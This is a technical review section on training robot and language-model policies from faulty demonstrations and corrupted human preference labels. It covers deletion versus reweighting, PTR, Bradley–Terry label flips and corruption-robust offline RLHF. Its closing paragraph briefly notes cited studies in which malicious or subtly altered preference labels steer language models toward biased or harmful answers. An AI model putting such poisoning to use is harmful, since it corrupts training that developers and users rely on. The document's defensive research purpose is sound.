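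The measure of success is the probability that a faulty demonstration ranks above a correct one, so 0.5 is chance. With 10% of demonstrations faulty, the method scored 0.92 on a heating and ventilation task, where ordinary influence functions scored 0.50. On a pendulum task, it scored 1.00 with up to 10% faulty, but only 0.53 with 15%. On a simulated quadrotor with 10% faulty, it averaged 0.67 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.47. Those figures are only possible if the ranking was perfect for two seeds and completely backwards for the third. For that third seed, deleting the top-ranked demonstrations would have removed good ones.

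Deletion also discarded correct demonstrations, even when the ranking was useful. Removing 30 of the 100 demonstrations caught between 12 and 20 of the 20 faulty ones, depending on the task. In the worst case, a lunar lander, it discarded 18 correct demonstrations and left eight faulty ones. The method also needs an example of the policy misbehaving, and one of its three scores needs a model of the machine.

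Attribution can remove part of a record instead of all of it. *D'BEAST* (2026) replays the training of a driving agent from a fixed log and can leave out either a whole update or only the penalty attached to it. If only the penalty is wrong, leaving it out keeps the rest of the experience.

### Keeping imperfect data

ADG, DMDR and IF-CPS were all tested on simulated faults. Evidence from real logs mostly concerns poor behaviour rather than false records, but it also suggests that deletion often discards useful data. *AgentBrew* (2026) trains language-model agents on raw real-world trajectories to use software tools. A language model ranked the trajectories by how well they matched their instructions. Agents trained on the best 15% scored 61.7 on tasks in Notion, a note-taking application, while agents trained on everything scored 70.1. Even adding the worst quarter raised the score by three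 points. This is only weak evidence about false records, because adding data also makes the dataset larger and a poor trajectory can still contain many sensible actions.

Wei and colleagues tested their diffusion policy on two real-robot tasks, adding data from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of 2.4 million robot episodes of very mixed quality. When clearing a table, a policy trained on 50 good demonstrations alone reached 68.2% task completion. Ordinary mixing of the extra data with the demonstrations added only 2% to 3%. Using the extra data only at suitable noise levels did up to 12% better than ordinary mixing. In a block-stacking task, the same method built towers up to 84% taller than training on the good demonstrations alone and up to 33% taller than ordinary mixing. Each policy had only 20 trials. The extra data helped less when the table task had 150 good demonstrations.

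One way to find a suitable noise level is to train a classifier to distinguish good data from poor data, then increase the noise until the classifier can no longer tell them apart. In a simulated pushing task, choosing a noise level for each record gave 93.5% success, compared with 87.0% for one level per dataset. ADG's detector relies on the same principle but doesn't need a set of known good data.

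Deletion sometimes works. Wei and colleagues cite Dexora, a robot policy that improved when its developers discarded the 80% of demonstrations that weren't smooth enough. But Wei and colleagues also tested a simulated sorting task with 50 correct demonstrations and 200 that put blocks in the wrong bins. Deleting the incorrect demonstrations gave 61.0% success, while mixing them with the correct ones gave 22.7%. Using the incorrect ones only at low noise levels, where the network learns how to grasp and place a block but not which bin to choose, gave 93.3%.

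## Errors in human demonstrations and preference labels

Human errors can be systematic. Someone who has misunderstood a sorting task, for example, will put the blocks in the wrong bins every time, whereas standard simulated noise corrupts each record independently. Human data also differ from sensor logs because demonstrators vary in skill and because a learner may have to infer unrecorded rewards from people's comparisons.

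### Mistakes that repeat within a person

Suppose $K$ people supply $m$ records each. Every person has a bias, which varies between people with variance $\tau^2$, and every record adds an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Km}.$$

With $\tau = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.32 if ten people each provide 1,000 records, but 0.10 if 100 people provide the same total. Collecting more records from the original ten would barely reduce the standard deviation, because the first term doesn't depend on $m$.

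Repeated mistakes also defeat defences that rely on the majority of records being right. If 30% of records are wrong and the errors are independent, a group of 11 has a 7.8% chance of being mostly wrong. That chance rises to 30% if one person supplied all 11 and each person's records are either all right or all wrong. Logging who supplied each record at least allows comparisons between people.

Differences in demonstrators' skill matter even when the records are accurate. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (PTR), from March 2026, concerns robot datasets that mix near-optimal demonstrations with hesitations and recoveries from mistakes. The paper counts recoveries among the weaker data, but a policy that copies demonstrations may need them to get back on course after its own mistakes.

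### Judging an action by what followed

PTR fine-tunes a vision-language-action model, a pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Ordinary fine-tuning copies all recorded actions with equal weight, while PTR gives more weight to actions whose consequences it can identify. It needs no rewards.

For each sequence of 16 actions, PTR takes the camera image recorded some time afterwards and converts it to a vector. It mixes this vector with vectors from other samples, and a small network, the scorer, has to pick out the right one given the situation and the actions. If $\hat p$ is the probability that the scorer assigns to the right one and $|Y|$ is the number of candidates, the score and the weight are

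$$T = \log\frac{\hat p}{1/|Y|}, \qquad w = \mathrm{clip}\left(e^{T/\beta},\ 0.25,\ 4\right).$$

With 100 candidates, a scorer at chance assigns the correct one a probability of 1%, so $T = 0$ and the weight is 1. At the starting value of $\beta = 1.5$, a probability of 0.2% gives a weight of 0.34, and any probability above 8% gives the maximum weight of 4. A sequence with no later image gets a weight of 1.

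The scorer could learn to match images of the same scene without using the actions. To discourage this, PTR shuffles the actions between samples and trains the scorer to match the image better with the real actions than with the shuffled ones. It also blocks the policy's gradient from passing through the weights, so training cannot lower the policy's loss by changing the weights.

Late in training, the average score was around 3 and $\beta$ had fallen to about 1.2, which puts a typical sample well past the upper limit. PTR divides the weighted loss by the sum of the weights, so samples that all have a weight of 4 count equally. PTR therefore seems to work mostly by reducing the influence of a minority of samples, by up to a factor of 16. The weights on LIBERO are consistent with this, with many near 4 and a few near 0.25.

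The score measures how distinctive an outcome is, not how good it is. Dropping a cup has a distinctive outcome, while holding it steady may not. The PTR paper proves that, with an ideal scorer and a very large pool, the average score approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes of the recorded actions and the outcomes in the pool. It argues that poor demonstrations tend to have less recognisable consequences, but acknowledges that PTR does not directly optimise task success.

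PTR is likely to miss a consistent human mistake. If an operator always releases blocks over the wrong bin, the scorer can learn what follows and will easily recognise it. However, PTR may penalise a rare but correct action less than the Robust Decision Transformer does, because PTR scores how well the outcome matches the action rather than how expected the action was.

### Four kinds of corrupted demonstrations

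The PTR team corrupted the training data for LIBERO and for RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, and left the test environments alone. They used four protocols:

- **Action noise:** Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in 30% of trajectories, to imitate an unsteady operator.
- **Truncation:** 25% of trajectories cut to between 40% and 70% of their length.
- **Wrong labels:** a randomly reassigned instruction for 20% of trajectories.
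- **Combined:** all three together.

Action noise lowered the success rate on LIBERO by 5.1 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 2.4 with PTR. The losses from the other protocols, in percentage points, were:

| Corruption | LIBERO, ordinary | LIBERO, PTR | RoboCasa, ordinary | RoboCasa, PTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 6.7 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| Wrong labels | 3.5 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
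| Combined | 12.9 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 9.8 |

Under combined corruption on RoboCasa, PTR succeeded in 45.8% of attempts and ordinary fine-tuning in 36.4%. Each method had 1,200 attempts, so chance in the test runs alone is very unlikely to explain that gap. On clean data the gap was 1.4 points, which chance could easily explain, and on LIBERO ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better.

It is less clear why PTR helps than how much it helps. The proposed explanation is that corrupted samples have outcomes that are harder to match. This makes sense for noisy actions, but it fits truncation and wrong instructions less well. Truncation removes about 11% of the data, including the endings of a quarter of the trajectories, but every remaining step is correct, and weighting cannot restore the missing data. A wrong instruction leaves the actions and their outcome consistent with each other.

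Some of the benefit may come from the four extra inputs that PTR gives the policy to summarise earlier steps, rather than from the weighting. A history can help a policy cope with unreliable records. On clean RoboCasa data, a version with these inputs but no weighting scored 54.4%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 55.6% for full PTR. The comparison on corrupted data does not include this version or any rival method for filtering or weighting demonstrations.

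The limits on the weights mattered more than the weighting itself. Without them, the score on clean RoboCasa data fell to 49.1%, below ordinary fine-tuning, because a few samples got weights above 10 and made training unstable.

### Tests on real robots

The PTR team also ran 12 tasks on three real robots: two humanoid upper bodies and a single arm, all with dexterous hands. The tasks included pouring water, stacking bowls and wiping a board. Each method had 20 attempts per task, so one attempt is worth five percentage points. These are the average success rates:

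| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | PTR |
|---|---|---|
| One robot's data at a time | 60.8% | 67.1% |
| All three robots and both simulators | 50.0% | 63.8% |

The 6.3-point gap in the first row is only about one and a half standard errors. The 13.8-point gap in the second is about three, and PTR was ahead on all 12 tasks. Pooling the data hurt ordinary fine-tuning badly, probably because similar images require different movements on different robots.

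None of these results measure robustness to naturally faulty records. The team describe the real-robot data as varied in quality, but they did not identify or count any errors in it, and they applied the four corruption protocols only in simulation. One group of tasks is called "Robust" because the experimenters changed the scene between attempts during testing. The real-robot results are better evidence about mixing data from different robots than about corruption.

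### How flipped labels change an inferred reward

Many tasks have no obvious reward to record, so developers show people two trajectories, or two answers from a language model, and ask which is better. The usual way to turn such choices into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a person prefers trajectory $\tau^1$ to $\tau^0$ with probability

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^0) = \sigma\big(r(\tau^1) - r(\tau^0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

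where $r$ is the total reward of a trajectory. The model therefore expects some disagreement even when every label is honest. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory changes nothing.

Suppose outcomes A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1.8 and 4, and many people compare B with A and C with A. Then 20% of the labels, chosen at random, get flipped:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
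| True reward | 0 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Share preferring it to A | – | 85.8% | 98.2% |
| Share after the flips | – | 71.5% | 78.9% |
| Inferred reward | 0 | 0.92 | 1.32 |

Flipping 20% of preference labels shrinks large inferred differences between outcomes more than small ones. At most 80% of the labels can favour the better outcome, however good it is, so its inferred advantage cannot exceed $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39.

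Errors in the inferred rewards can change which policy looks best. Under the true rewards, a policy that always leads to B has a value of 1.8, and one that leads to A or C with equal probability has a value of 2.0. Under the inferred rewards, their values are 0.92 and 0.66, so the learner picks the worse policy no matter how many labels it has. The standard random noise on recorded rewards would leave the ranking unchanged on average.

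If 20% of preference labels are flipped at random, a learner that knew this rate could correct for it by modeling the probability that a label favors $\tau^1$ as $0.2 + 0.6\,\sigma(r(\tau^1)-r(\tau^0))$. This correction works only when the flips are random. If some raters always prefer the longer answer, their labels agree with each other, and the reward model will learn to give longer answers higher rewards.

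### Robust rewards, then cautious planning

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2024) gives guarantees that hold even when an adversary can alter both the trajectories and the labels in a share $\epsilon$ of the comparisons. The guarantees therefore cover consistent mistakes by a few raters, as long as those raters supplied no more than that share. The theory assumes a linear Markov decision process, and the method requires $\epsilon$ as an input.

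The method first estimates the rewards by trimmed maximum likelihood. It looks for the reward parameters $\theta$, and the set $S$ containing a share $1-\epsilon$ of the $N$ comparisons, that together make the labels most probable:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta\ \max_{|S|=(1-\epsilon)N}\ \sum_{n\in S}\log P_\theta(o^n\mid x^n).$$

Here $o^n$ is the label and $x^n$ is the difference between the features of the two trajectories. Trying every possible set would take too long, so the method alternates between fitting $\theta$ and discarding the comparisons that $\theta$ makes least probable, until the improvement is tiny. Before this, it rescales the features and filters out outliers, because trimming alone does not handle altered trajectories.

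In the example, 1,000 comparisons of C with A would give 789 votes for C and 211 for A after the flips. Discarding the 200 least probable votes leaves 789 to 11, which implies a reward of 4.3 for C, close to the true 4. Doing the same for B leaves 715 to 85, which implies a reward of 2.1, compared with the true 1.8. The estimate for B is too high because trimming can't distinguish genuine votes for A from flipped ones, so it removes some of both.

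In the second stage, a corruption-robust offline method, such as Zhang and colleagues' robust value iteration, uses the estimated rewards to learn the policy from a separate part of the data.

### What the comparisons have to cover

Unlike datasets with recorded rewards, preference datasets need informative differences between the paired trajectories as well as informative transitions. If both trajectories in every pair brake at the same place, the labels can't be used to determine whether braking there is good, no matter how many pairs there are.

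When the differences cover every direction in feature space, the estimate $\hat\theta$ is close to the truth and the two stages above are enough. With weaker coverage, very different rewards may fit the labels almost equally well. In that case, Mandal and colleagues keep all the plausible rewards and look for a policy that does well even under the one that is worst for it. They measure each policy against a reference policy because comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the rewards.

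To find that policy, the method searches over the rewards, which requires knowing how the best achievable value changes with them. One version estimates this by repeatedly perturbing the rewards at random and rerunning the robust offline method. This takes on the order of $H^{3/2}d^5/\epsilon^3$ runs for $H$ steps, $d$ features and a corrupted fraction $\epsilon$ of the data. Ignoring constants, ten features and 1% corruption would require 100 billion runs even for a one-step problem.

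The other version uses a new offline method that also returns the average features its policy visits. In a linear model, these averages give the direction of change directly, so the method needs far fewer runs and the bound improves. This version relies on a different coverage condition from the first, and in general neither condition implies the other.

| Coverage | Lasting loss grows with | Cut in $\epsilon$ needed to halve it |
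|---|---|---|
| Every direction | almost $\epsilon$ | about 2-fold |
| Low relative condition number | $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 16-fold |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | $\sqrt\epsilon$ | 4-fold |

The table shows only how the loss changes when corruption is rare. The first bound also contains the factor $e^{2L}$, where $L$ limits the size of a trajectory's feature vector and can be as large as $\sqrt H$. For 100 steps, this factor could reach nearly 500 million. It reflects a difficulty with comparisons, which is that when one trajectory is much better than another, almost everyone prefers it, so the labels contain little information about how much better it is.

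### Preferences of several agents

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that share an environment but have different goals, so there is no single reward to maximise. Each pair of trajectories has one label per agent, and the method infers a separate reward for each agent.

The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. The Nash gap measures how far the agents' policies are from an equilibrium by adding up what each agent could gain by changing alone. If one of three warehouse robots could gain 2 by taking another route, and the other two could gain nothing, the gap is 2.

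The data must cover both the equilibrium and what happens when each agent deviates from it alone, because otherwise the learner cannot tell whether an agent would gain by deviating. Nika and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the lasting Nash gap is of order $n\sqrt\epsilon$ for $n$ agents, ignoring other factors. If the data cover every direction, the gap is almost proportional to $n\epsilon$.

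The single-agent method for achieving the $\sqrt\epsilon$ rate has no known counterpart for these games. The alternative uses the difference between the average features of the two behaviour policies that produced the trajectories in each pair as a rough guide to which plausible rewards would make the gap largest. This guide is biased, but the $\sqrt\epsilon$ rate provably still holds.

Both of these methods evaluate every possible joint policy, which is feasible only for tiny problems. Nika and colleagues therefore also consider coarse correlated equilibria, in which the agents can coordinate through a shared random signal and no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. A method for finding such an equilibrium keeps the $\sqrt\epsilon$ rate and runs in quasi-polynomial time. The running time includes a term $(nd)^{\log(1/\epsilon)}$, which is about six million for three agents,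 ten features and 1% corruption.

It remains open whether $\sqrt\epsilon$ is the best possible rate under the weaker coverage. The multi-agent paper is purely theoretical, and the single-agent work includes only preliminary grid-world simulations.

### From the theorems to language models

Training a language model on human preferences usually combines offline and online learning. Developers fit a reward model to a fixed set of human comparisons, then train the language model on the reward model's scores for newly generated answers. These new answers do not correct the reward model, so labeling mistakes in the comparisons can keep affecting the language model's training.

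Nika and colleagues cite several studies of attacks on this process, and warn that malicious feedback or subtly altered labels can steer a model towards biased or harmful answers. These studies show that the threat is real, but not that trimming or pessimism would stop it. The proofs require rewards that are linear in known features, whereas the reward models in use are large neural networks. Mandal and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work, and expect them to be challenging.
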